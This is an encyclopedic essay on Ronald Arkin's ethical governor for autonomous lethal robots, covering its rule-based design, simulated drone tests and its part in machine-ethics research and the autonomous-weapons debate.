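# Ronald Arkin's influence on machine ethics and robot ethics institutions

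## What is Arkin's ethical governor, and how does it work?

Ronald C. Arkin is an American roboticist who joined the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in 1987, directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory and is now a professor emeritus there. His field is behaviour-based robotics, which builds a robot's conduct out of simple routines that link sensor readings to movement, and he published a textbook on it in 1998. He is also known for the ethical governor, a software module that checks a robot's proposed lethal actions against coded rules and blocks any that break them. The governor later became a standard example in machine ethics, the study of how to build machines whose behaviour follows ethical rules or reasoning. It also comes up often in arguments over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated.

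The US Army Research Office funded the work with a grant of $290,437 that ran from July 2006 to June 2009, according to Arkin's curriculum vitae. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes two tasks. The first was an online survey about lethal robots, which polled roboticists, policymakers, people with military experience and the general public. Of the respondents, 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, and 66% wanted a robot held to higher ethical standards than a soldier. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his 20s or 30s, so these results are weak evidence of what the public at large thinks. The second task was to build an artificial "conscience" for a robot, and this work produced the governor.

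Arkin first set out the design in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the 117-page report to a wider readership in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008). He called it fascinating and reprinted its conclusions, in which Arkin described these first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". In 2009, Arkin built a working prototype with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the same laboratory and published a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

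### The thesis

In his 2010 article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin was convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he did not expect them to be perfectly ethical in battle. The result would be fewer noncombatant deaths and less damage to civilian property, ideally without making missions less effective.

Much of the article is about how badly people behave in war. Arkin draws on a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office about soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

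Arkin then gives six reasons why a robot might do better. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unclear who the target is. It may eventually have better sensors than a person, and it can combine reports from many sources faster. Engineers can leave out fear and anger. They can also avoid "scenario fulfillment", people's tendency under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin thinks contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report the violations it records, and its presence alone might restrain the soldiers.

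The survey figures support this comparison's claims about humans but not its claims about robots, which depend on technology that Arkin expected to arrive. He wrote that it was "too early to tell whether this venture will be successful".

### Rules and notation

The governor sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out. Arkin named it after James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the engine's speed within safe bounds. Because Arkin's governor is an add-on, an engineer could in principle fit it to robots with quite different control software.

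The governor's rules come from international humanitarian law and rules of engagement. International humanitarian law, also called the laws of war, governs conduct in war. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force, and they must comply with the laws of war. Rules from the laws of war are stored in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without special two-key permission, while the rules of engagement for a given mission are stored in a short-term memory.

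Each rule, or constraint, is a small record. It holds a type (prohibition or obligation), the rule's origin, a description in plain language, a flag for whether the rule is active, and a logical formula that the software can evaluate. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for instance, has the formula "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. ("Discriminated" here means identified with enough certainty.)

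Arkin's notation is compact:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S_i | situation i, in which the robot finds itself |
| ρ | a response that the robot's behavioural controller proposes |
| P | the set of all possible responses |
| ρ_lethal-ij | lethal response j in situation i, such as firing a particular weapon |
| P_l-ethical, P_l-unethical | the lethal responses that the rules permit, and those they do not |
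| ø | the null response: no lethal action |
| C, c_k | the full set of constraints, and one constraint within it |
| C_Forbidden, C_Obligate | the active prohibitions, and the active obligations |
| (p, λ) | the class given to a stimulus, such as "combatant", and the certainty of that label |
| τ | the certainty that the mission requires for that class |

No response the robot carries out may belong to the set of unethical lethal responses (P_l-unethical). If a proposed lethal response falls outside the set of ethical ones (P_l-ethical), the governor replaces it with the null response (ø), so the robot does not attack. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a fuller 2012 account by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes how the governor can also substitute an acceptable response.

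### From proposed attack to permission

The process starts when the behavioural controller proposes a lethal response. By then, the robot must have authority to use lethal force, there must be a military need for it, and a human must have accepted responsibility.

The governor then gathers evidence. One component takes in sensor data, target information, the proposed response and mission details such as the boundaries of the area of operations. It turns them into simple statements, for example that the target is inside a designated kill zone or close to a medical facility, and posts these to a shared store called a blackboard. The software recomputes the statements for each new proposed response.

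The next step is to identify the target. Distinction is the legal duty to tell combatants from civilians and from fighters who have surrendered or are wounded. The governor implements this duty as a threshold, τ. If λ, the certainty that the target is a combatant, is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre to get a better reading. If an already identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner.

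With a target identified, the governor evaluates the constraints, prohibitions first. The attack can go ahead only if

- every constraint in C_Forbidden is false, and
- at least one constraint in C_Obligate is true.

The ethical governor allows an attack only if no rule prohibits it and at least one order in the rules of engagement requires it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a 2009 technical report, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan defend the second condition because it helps assign responsibility. If a robot may fire only where somebody has written an order to fire, that person can be held to account for the order.

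The last check concerns proportionality, the legal ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and goes through the points from which the robot could release it. It rejects any release point that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then compares that harm with a table that limits collateral damage according to military necessity, rated from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Level 1 allows none, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If the harm exceeds the limit, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

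Arkin and colleagues describe this as a mixture of two kinds of ethics. The prohibitions protect civilians' rights and allow no trade-offs, while the choice among the remaining options is utilitarian and made by adding up harms. They also follow the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of "double intention", which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian deaths. This is stricter than the traditional principle of double effect, which excuses civilian deaths that the attacker foresees but does not intend.

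The table only crudely approximates the law. Its designers called the values purely hypothetical, and at level 5 it rules nothing out.

When the governor blocks an attack, it sends a signal to a final gate in front of the robot's actuators. In the prototype, the robot then resumed its mission. The governor also notifies the human operator and the robot's planning software of which constraint failed, and the software can look for another course of action.

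### The convoy

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan tested the prototype in MissionLab, their laboratory's simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, a fixed-wing drone flies a set route with orders to attack enemy troops and vehicles inside two kill zones. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. The mission has a military necessity of 2, so the governor may allow only low collateral damage.

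In the second kill zone, the drone finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The controller proposes an attack.

No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, which is inside the zone and is neither a hospital nor cultural property. One obligation does apply: "Enemy convoys must be engaged." The attack therefore passes both tests and goes on to the proportionality step, for which the designers had made up figures like these for a small convoy:

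| Weapon | Effectiveness | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The governor selects the GBU-12. It rejects a release point whose structural-damage circle covers the hospital, because hitting the hospital would break the laws of war. It also rejects any point that would damage the apartment building, because a necessity of 2 does not justify that much harm. It keeps searching until it finds a point that spares both buildings and keeps expected civilian casualties low. The governor permits the strike even though it cannot find a point that reduces those casualties to zero, so anyone in the taxi may die.

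This outcome depends a good deal on the order of the search. The algorithm stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release point, so it never reaches the Hellfire, whose radius of harm to noncombatants is a hundredth of the bomb's. The Hellfire might have spared the people in the taxi, but it would have had a much smaller chance of stopping the convoy. The governor minimises the harm from the most effective acceptable weapon, which can be more than the least harm possible. The check on the apartment building covers only structural damage, within 500 feet. The bomb's radius of harm to noncombatants is four times as wide, so people inside an undamaged building could still be at risk.

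All of this happened in a simulation, which supplied the identification of the convoy. The designers had also set the controller to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop. In a companion scenario, loosely based on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor suppressed the strike because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. These runs show that the rules and the search work as designed once the facts are known. They do not test the thesis, since no human soldier faced the same situations and nothing in them was hard to identify. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that accurate target identification was beyond the state of the art in most situations, and that they were assuming it would become possible.

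### The rest of the architecture

The governor is one of four parts that Arkin listed for the Army, and the only one meant to block an unethical action after the robot has proposed it. Ethical behavioural control works earlier, by building the constraints into the robot's routines so that they do not generate unethical responses. After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the damage done with the damage the governor had predicted. If the damage is much worse than predicted, the adaptor raises a number that the designers call guilt, though they add that the robot feels nothing. The number can only rise during a mission, unless an operator overrides it. As it passes set thresholds, the robot loses its weapons, the most destructive first, until it can only do jobs such as reconnaissance. The weighting is debatable because the same civilian deaths can add less guilt on a more important mission.

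Before a mission, the responsibility advisor requires the operator to read each obligation that could lead the robot to kill, and to accept it by ticking a box. Arkin and colleagues would also let a human, but never the robot, override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". The advisor would first warn that person of the consequences and require them to accept responsibility for the override.

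## How did the governor become a standard example in machine ethics?

Surveys of the field provide the clearest evidence of the governor's standing. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) begin their review of working systems with Arkin's and write that researchers generally credit his group with the first implementation of ethical machine reasoning. Dennis and Fisher considered only programs that reason explicitly about ethical concepts, and found few. The governor was an early design with a full architecture and a worked example, and it had little competition, which probably explains much of its fame.

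### Was it the first?

The dates do not fully support this credit. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) classified 48 systems, several of which are older than Arkin's 2007 report. Some use deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

| System | Date | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller (Ashley and McLaren) | 1994 | Compares real cases in which someone has to decide whether to tell the truth |
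| SIROCCO (McLaren) | 2003 | Takes a new case in engineering ethics and finds the relevant parts of the professional code and similar past cases |
| W.D. (Anderson, Anderson and Armen) | 2004 | Asks the user to score how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties, then picks the best weighted total |
| Deontic logic prover (Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello) | 2005 | Checks formal proofs about what an agent ought to do or may do |
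| MedEthEx (Anderson, Anderson and Armen) | 2006 | Learns rules from experts' judgments on medical cases and gives advice |
| Ethical governor (Arkin) | 2007 design, 2009 prototype | Blocks a simulated drone's attack |

Like the other older programs, and unlike the governor, MedEthEx only gives advice. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save their life, the program advises the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, and the nurse can ignore the advice. But MedEthEx plainly reasons about ethical concepts, so by Dennis and Fisher's own definition it has a better claim to be first than the governor does.

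Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, credits the first rule-based governors to a 2006 paper by Bringsjord's group rather than to Arkin. Bringsjord's group wrote its rules in formal logic, but the software was slow, and even simple contradictions between rules made it hard to guarantee how the system would behave. Arkin's group knew this work and cited it as an example of the logic in which a constraint could be written.

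Arkin's claim is therefore narrower. His group appears to have been the first to build an ethical check into a robot's control software and show it stopping an action proposed by the robot's controller in complete simulated missions.

### What other designers took over

The governor is a separate module that applies explicit rules and can veto proposed actions, and these three features recur in later systems. Most of the systems that Dennis and Fisher reviewed veto or rank the actions that underlying software suggests.

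Ethan, which Dennis and several colleagues published in 2016, keeps the governor's separate module and explicit rules but drops its veto. It deals with emergencies involving unmanned aircraft. A planner proposes several courses of action and labels each with the collisions it might cause or the rules of the air it would break. Ethan then picks the plan with the least serious violations, treating harm to people as the most serious, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. A veto would be of little use here because every available plan may break some rule, whereas Arkin's governor can always fall back on not firing.

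Dennis and Fisher also noticed that the governors were the only systems whose designers explicitly split the work into two stages, one that turns sensor data into logical statements and one that decides what to do about them. Their own proposed architecture takes this split further. It has a central "ethical arbiter" that draws on several evidence-gathering modules, each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation, such as safety or privacy.

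Some later designers may have reached the idea independently of Arkin, since putting a safety check in front of a machine's actuators is ordinary engineering. The later systems also share a weakness with the governor. Dennis and Fisher found that in most case studies of these systems, the evidence stage was very simple or the researchers supplied the facts themselves.

### The healthcare governor

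The most certain reuse of the governor is Arkin's own. In 2017, he and his student Shim described a robot that monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and intervenes when something goes wrong. People with Parkinson's often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers miss many facial cues. This can lead caregivers to stigmatise patients, and the quality of care can suffer.

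The robot works in the same two stages as the military version, starting from cues such as a raised voice. Its rules are again prohibitions and obligations, but each now comes with a response. Yelling and foul language are prohibited. The obligations include keeping the patient safe, which takes priority over the others. When either person breaks a rule, the robot speaks or gestures. According to Nallur, the rules come from the medical literature, and the responses come from medical guidelines and expert reviews.

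Dennis and Fisher describe the basic architecture as the same. The two stages are the same, but the governor's role changes greatly. The military governor restrains a machine. The healthcare governor responds to people's behaviour, so it has no proposed action to veto and does nothing until a rule prompts it to act. Obligations limit the drone, which cannot attack without one, whereas in the healthcare version a breached obligation prompts the robot to act.

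Nallur compares ten implementations and lists a user study for only three, including this one, but reports no results. The project is good evidence that Arkin's architecture can be adapted from war to medicine, but the existence of a study does not show whether the robot helps patients.

### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory developed a different ethical check, called a consequence engine. Like the governor, it is a separate layer, but it simulates what would happen if the robot took each of its options. The simulation includes nearby people and robots, with simple assumptions about how they move and where they are going.

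The experiments placed a robot in a space with a hole in the ground and a second robot that stood in for a person. For each move it considered, the software predicted how close the "person" and the robot would each come to danger, and how close the robot would get to its goal. It combined these into a weighted sum and chose the move with the highest score. The 2014 version ran on small e-puck robots and evaluated every move on a grid. A later version, by Vanderelst and Winfield, ran on humanoid Nao robots and evaluated only a sample of the moves.

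Both designs predict harm, since the governor estimates casualties before it permits a strike. They differ most in how they handle inaction. Under Arkin's governor, holding fire is always acceptable, whereas a consequence engine can predict that the person will fall into the hole if the robot carries on with its task, and can send the robot to intercept them. The Bristol group modelled this on Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They also tested their design on physical robots, which Arkin's group had not done with the 2009 prototype.

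The scoring is fragile, however. Nallur warns that a small change in the code, even a typo that doesn't stop the program from running, could reverse the robot's priorities. Formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to check a program against a stated requirement, can catch some such errors. In 2015, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot would suffer it. This allowed them to use a model checker, a tool that looks for violations in every state a model of the program can reach.

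This kind of verification can show that the program follows its stated priorities in every situation the model covers, but not that the priorities are right or that the simulation predicts people's movements correctly. It can also be slow. Nallur reports that checking four properties for Ethan took four days.

Arkin's influence on the consequence engine is less clear than his influence on the healthcare governor. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify all three systems as combining rules with optimisation, but this only shows that they are technically similar.

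### How surveys describe the governor

The governor is one of four parts of Arkin's architecture, and the surveys vary in how well they distinguish it from the other three. Tolmeijer and colleagues list all four correctly.

Nallur presents the governor, ethical behavioural control and the ethical adaptor as alternatives, and leaves out the responsibility advisor. Nallur says the governor ensures that the robot never considers an unethical act, which is closer to the job of behavioural control. Nallur also says the adaptor turns unethical actions into ethical ones, but in Arkin's design it takes weapons away after damage has been done. Nallur objects that the architecture has no way to decide whether an act is permissible. The 2009 prototype does include such a test, but Nallur was working from a 2008 conference paper.

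Dennis and Fisher are more accurate, but their wording suggests that the governor blocks an attack if any obligation is unfulfilled. In fact, one applicable obligation is enough. The surveys also differ on how to classify the governor. Tolmeijer and colleagues call Arkin's approach rule-based, while Dennis and Fisher, like Nallur, use Arkin's own term, constraint-based.

### Work since 2024

The neglect of the other three parts has had at least one visible effect. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter for groups of machines that learn and act together, and name the ethical governor and the consequence engine as its "closest conceptual antecedents". Like Arkin's governor, the filter is an add-on to existing control software. In place of a yes-or-no check, it looks for the action u that makes this sum as small as possible:

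‖u − u_base‖² + ηΨ(u)

Here u_base is the proposed action, and the first term measures how far the filter departs from it. Ψ is the weighted total of norm violations, which is zero if the action satisfies every norm. η sets how much violations count.

This extends Arkin's design but gives up the strict veto. Suppose a norm limits a robot's speed to 1, the controller proposes 3, and Ψ is the amount by which the speed exceeds the limit. With η at 2, the filter chooses a speed of 2, which is still double the limit. The robot slows down to 1 only when η is 4 or more. Arkin's prohibitions do not allow such trade-offs.

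Batzorig and colleagues also add up violations over time and call the total "mechanical guilt". They present this as an advance on governors, which judge individual actions. The comparison is fair for the governor alone, but Arkin's ethical adaptor already kept a running total of guilt. Of Arkin's work, they cite only the 2009 paper on the governor.

They tested their filter on four simulated agents crossing a shared space. Near-collisions fell from 18.7% to 2.4% of time steps, but task completion also fell, from 96.4% to 91.5%. They did not test an ethical governor on the same task and list that comparison as future work, so there is no evidence yet that the extension performs better than the governor.

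Batzorig and colleagues include two more designs from 2026 in the same line of work. One is a "neuro-symbolic ethical governor" for robots that handle objects, and the other is GRACE, an architecture meant to keep AI systems safe and ethical. They describe both as combining a learned component that assesses risk with a symbolic one that reasons about obligations. By this description, the designs extend the governor by using machine learning for part of the evidence stage, where Arkin's prototype relied on facts from a simulator.

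Other recent papers merely cite Arkin. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, proposes checks that software agents run on their own behaviour, a subject close to the governor, but mentions Arkin in a footnote about whether robots should ever deceive people. The paper also has a 2020 copyright date, so it is weak evidence of current interest. The phrase "governor module" also appears in literary criticism, in a chapter by Slocombe and Dennis (2021) on the fictional robot Murderbot, but the shared term does not show that the fiction borrowed from Arkin.

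The governor, a simulation from 2009, may still be a standard example partly because machine ethics has no shared test that could clearly show a later design to be better. In *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (2026), Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan write that the field is still characterised by toy examples and has no agreed way to compare systems. They know of no benchmark for ethical decision-making by learning systems that is used outside the team that made it.

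### Is filtering the same as moral reasoning?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thinks the whole approach is a mistake. In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), he calls the comparison with a steam engine's governor "dangerously misleading". His first objection is that armies have a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants it to stay within safe limits and has no reason to interfere with the governor. An army wants its robots to win, and impartial rules would sometimes favour the enemy.

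Matthias also argues that a mechanical governor corrects deviations from a set value, whereas morality has no such reference point and depends on conscience and dissent. Third, he objects that Arkin confuses law, rules of engagement and moral rules.

Matthias gave examples in an interview with the German journalists Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*. Arkin's book quotes the rules of engagement for the Kosovo conflict. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects from attack, while another makes enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they fly over enemy territory. Matthias read the second rule as covering airliners, which would make it contradict the first. He added that a closed circle of military officials writes such rules, without democratic control. He also said that a machine would have obeyed where people in Nazi Germany refused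 orders and saved lives, and where soldiers in the Arab Spring would not shoot at their fellow citizens.

The Kosovo example is the weakest part of this case. Arkin's governor checks prohibitions before obligations, so a ban on attacking civilian aircraft would override an order to attack planes in enemy airspace, as long as someone had coded the ban and the robot had identified the plane correctly. The governor can also reject an order that breaks its rules, though a human can override this.

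Arkin's best answer to the wider objection comes from his 2007 report, written before Matthias's article. In the conclusions that Schneier reprinted, Arkin says his main goal is to enforce the laws of war, and refers to "bounded morality". On this view, the governor does not need a conscience as long as it keeps a robot within rules that soldiers must already obey, and does so more reliably than they do.

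This is a reasonable defence of the device, but it concedes much of Matthias's point about morality. Even the limited goal of following the law is demanding. Schieman, in the journal *Existenz*, treats the ability to follow the law as a precondition for any ethical autonomous weapon, and argues that the laws of war are especially hard to follow because they are abstract and layered.

Dennis and colleagues argue that a machine should be able to justify its choices by citing the moral qualities at stake. They note that a system built on the laws of war may forbid attacks on cultural sites without linking the ban to any underlying value. Their description matches Arkin's governor, which can report that it blocked a strike because of a cemetery but has no representation of why cemeteries deserve protection.

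Matthias is therefore right that the governor does not reason morally in this fuller sense. Arkin's thesis that robots could behave better than soldiers does not require such reasoning, because it is about conduct. The difference matters most when an attack is lawful but wrong. A soldier might refuse to carry it out, but the governor will allow it if it passes the proportionality check and the rules of engagement require it.

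## What part have Arkin and the governor played in the debate over autonomous weapons?

Opponents of autonomous weapons helped make the governor known outside machine ethics. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for stopping such weapons before they exist, treats the governor as one of the mechanisms engineers hoped would make the weapons obey the laws of war. The report described how the software assesses a strike, listed Arkin's reasons for thinking that a robot could behave better than a soldier, and then argued that no such mechanism would work. Anyone who claims that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian deaths has to explain how, and Arkin's explanation was detailed enough for opponents to criticize.

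The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who supports a ban, describes the argument as two rounds between Arkin and his critics. In the first, Arkin gives his reasons for expecting better conduct from robots, and the critics reply that robots cannot reliably tell legitimate targets from illegitimate ones. Arkin offers the governor, along with a human operator who can monitor the robot's reasoning and intervene. Sparrow finds both inadequate, arguing that the governor does not help a robot identify what it sees. He adds that a robot that waits for an operator loses its speed and its independence from radio links, which are what make autonomy attractive to armies, while a robot that decides for itself when to ask must already be able to recognise a hard case.

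Arkin's arguments are stronger in the second round of the debate than in the first. Identifying targets is much easier in restricted settings, and Arkin argues that a robot only has to match human soldiers, who often behave badly. Sparrow largely accepts the point about restricted settings but disputes using human soldiers' conduct as the standard.

The rounds are ordered more by the logic of the argument than by date. Arkin designed the governor in 2007, five years before the Human Rights Watch report, and he started from the comparison with soldiers rather than falling back on it later. Sparrow also says that Arkin systematically underestimates how hard it is to tell targets apart. Arkin's texts only partly support this, since he and his colleagues had acknowledged that the problem was unsolved. Sparrow's criticism is therefore stronger against using the weapons than against researching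 them.

### At the United Nations and the Red Cross

Christof Heyns, then the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, consulted specialists in October 2012 and in February 2013, at the European University Institute. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) came out that April. Its acknowledgments do not list the specialists who attended, but Arkin's influence is visible in the text. Heyns names the ethical governor as a proposal for making robots follow the law, and cites Arkin's book, the 2007 technical report and a position paper on responsibility.

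Heyns accepted much of Arkin's case. He agreed that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic, that they could hold fire until someone shot at them, and that they could record what they did. He could foresee them complying with the law in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. He still asked states to suspend the testing, production, transfer, deployment and use of these weapons until they agreed on an international framework.

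In March 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) brought government experts from 21 states and 13 independent experts to Geneva. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) includes Arkin's paper for the meeting, alongside papers by critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The meeting was confidential, so the summary names no speakers and nobody can trace particular remarks to Arkin. Some participants argued, as Arkin does, that there may be a duty to develop technology that could spare civilians. The highlights do not mention the governor, but they cast doubt on software of its kind. According to them, programs that could make the judgments required by distinction and proportionality were impossible with the technology of the time and unlikely in the foreseeable future.

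Governments held their first meeting on autonomous weapons from 13 to 16 May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon. Arkin spoke there and debated Sharkey. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014), a coalition that wants a ban, reported that no country argued vigorously for the weapons, although the Czech Republic and Israel each spoke about their desirability. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, the main common ground was the need for "meaningful human control" over attacks. Both groups are campaigners, but the ICRC had also found broad recognition in March that human control mattered, though it was less clear what that control would involve.

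The governor fit poorly with this emphasis. Arkin's design requires a human to have written an order covering the attack, but its purpose is to let a robot make the final decision lawfully without a human.

### Can a machine tell who is a civilian?

Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier understands her fear and the game, and holds fire. A robot might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. In many recent wars, fighters have worn no uniform, so soldiers have to identify them by what they do and seem to intend. Sparrow adds that even a reliable weapon detector would not be enough to identify fighters, because in many parts of the world men carry guns as a matter of honour.

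Proportionality raises a similar difficulty. In another of Human Rights Watch's examples, an aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city. A school bus may drive into the area at any moment, and the military value of killing the leader may change during the war. The governor's prototype recalculated the expected harm for each release point but took the military necessity of its mission as given.

The governor's certainty threshold is a safeguard only if the certainty figure is accurate, because a robot that assigns high certainty to a wrong judgment about the mother will still meet the threshold.

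The best reply is to limit where the weapons operate. In the paper for the ICRC, Arkin expected robots to outperform soldiers mainly under "bounded morality", in narrow and highly specific situations. Sparrow agrees that identification is much easier in anti-submarine warfare, where there are few civilians, and in air combat. Heyns gives the example of a robot that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield. Some cases remain hard even in these settings, because a badly wounded soldier can look much like one lying in ambush, and a crippled warship may have the same radar profile as a working one.

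This reply makes Arkin's position more plausible but also less important, because few civilian lives can be saved where there are few civilians. Arkin's evidence about misconduct came from soldiers and marines in Iraq, who were fighting among civilians, and he told the ICRC that robots could help most where fighters are most likely to break the law. Identifying people would often be hardest for a robot in those same places.

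Some supporters of a ban now regret relying on this objection. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the early focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake". One weakness of the objection is that it loses force as machines become more accurate.

### Are human soldiers the right comparison?

Arkin argues that if robots can follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, using them would save civilians and may even be a moral duty. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's own view that armies should use precision-guided weapons when fighting in cities. He thinks the organisation contradicts itself by demanding a ban before research has shown whether robots would protect civilians better.

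The conditional is reasonable, but nobody had shown that its condition was met. In the paper for the ICRC, Arkin called his laboratory's work "baby-steps" and expected success "not soon and not easily". Heyns put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapons, which seems right when the people at risk from a mistake have no say.

A third option is a weapon that a person controls from a distance, which some participants at the ICRC meeting thought could provide many of the same benefits. A drone pilot in another country has no need to shoot first in self-defence, so one of Arkin's main reasons for preferring robots does not apply. Arkin answers that abuses have occurred with remotely piloted drones too. Those abuses show that distance does not guarantee good conduct, but they are not evidence that removing the pilot would improve it.

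Human Rights Watch objects that the comparison leaves out compassion. It gives the example of a child who points a gun at a soldier. Shooting may be lawful, but the soldier might think of his or her own children and try to capture the child instead. Arkin measures success by compliance with the law, so this mercy would not count in the soldier's favour. Heyns similarly argues that machines built to meet a minimum standard cannot exceed it.

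Human Rights Watch goes too far when it says that robots would have to follow orders "no matter how inhumane". The governor is meant to block some orders. But a ruler who wants to use robots against the population can have them built without a governor, or with different rules.

Sparrow disputes the standard itself. If soldiers typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants, an army still could not excuse deliberately or negligently killing two by pointing out that others kill three. In Sparrow's view, we can demand that soldiers fully comply with the rules because they are able to, even if they seldom do. Sending a machine that we expect to break the rules is defensible only if the number of deaths is all that matters.

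I̶t is a strong argument against complacency, but less strong against replacing a worse method with a better one.

 The civilian who would have been the third death has good reason to prefer the machine.

The total number of civilian deaths also depends on how many wars there are. Heyns warns that states may fight more readily when their own soldiers are safe. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each conflict but states fought three times as many conflicts, the total would rise by half. Arkin lists Heyns's concern among the counterarguments and says he has answered it elsewhere.

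### Who is responsible for a wrongful killing?

A robot cannot bear responsibility, so Heyns considers whether programmers, manufacturers, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the robot or political leaders could. Each is a doubtful candidate. The law holds commanders liable for a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and did nothing, but a commander may not understand the robot's software well enough to foresee what it will do. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would often have to do so in a foreign country and could not afford to. Heyns concludes that if a weapon makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for what it does, its use should count as unlawful.

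Arkin's reply is the responsibility advisor, which requires the operator to accept each order that could lead the robot to kill. Heyns takes up the general idea, suggesting that states could require someone to accept responsibility in advance, and cites Arkin's position paper. This is one of the clearest signs of Arkin's influence on a UN text. Heyns also suggests fitting recorders and reviewing the footage whenever a robot uses lethal force.

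An operator who accepts responsibility in advance has to answer for an attack, but may not be guilty of a crime. According to the ICRC summary, a war crime conviction may require knowledge or intent. Someone who accepts the order "Enemy convoys must be engaged" does not intend the robot to mistake aid trucks for an enemy convoy. The state, and perhaps the manufacturer, could still be liable, so the gap in responsibility is mainly in criminal law.

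### Does killing by machine violate human dignity?

For Heyns, the most important question is whether it is wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill someone, even an enemy fighter. He thinks a human being should make that decision and bear the moral weight of each death. A better governor would not answer this objection, because it applies even to a robot that follows the law perfectly.

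Sparrow develops the idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat their enemies as persons even in war. When a robot selects a target, it can seem that nobody has decided whether that person should die. Sparrow gives the obvious reply that a robot is a tool, and the officer who launches it does the killing. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who will die either.

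Sparrow therefore relies on shared convention instead. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill expresses contempt for the victim, and common understandings partly determine what counts as contempt, much as they determine what counts as mistreating a corpse. This avoids the problem with the missile, but it makes the case for a ban depend on attitudes that could change.

Human Rights Watch also appeals to public opinion through the Martens Clause, a rule in the laws of war that refers to "the dictates of public conscience". Its evidence includes Arkin's survey for the Army, although Arkin had presented the results as descriptive. In the paper for the ICRC, Arkin was impatient with arguments from "horror and Hollywood" when civilian lives were at stake. This complaint is fair about some campaigning, but it does not resolve Heyns's question. Heyns accepts that the machines might save lives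 and asks whether using them would still be wrong.

### Arkin's position on a ban

Sparrow calls Arkin perhaps the most vocal and enthusiastic advocate of developing autonomous weapons, but in the paper for the ICRC, Arkin also supported a moratorium so that the technology would have to meet international standards before anyone considered deploying it. He was "not averse" to a ban, but he opposed adopting one before research had shown whether robots could protect civilians. He also thought a ban would be unenforceable and preferred to control how armies use the weapons. He thought existing law seemed adequate for this at first glance, but he was open to changing it if it wasn't.

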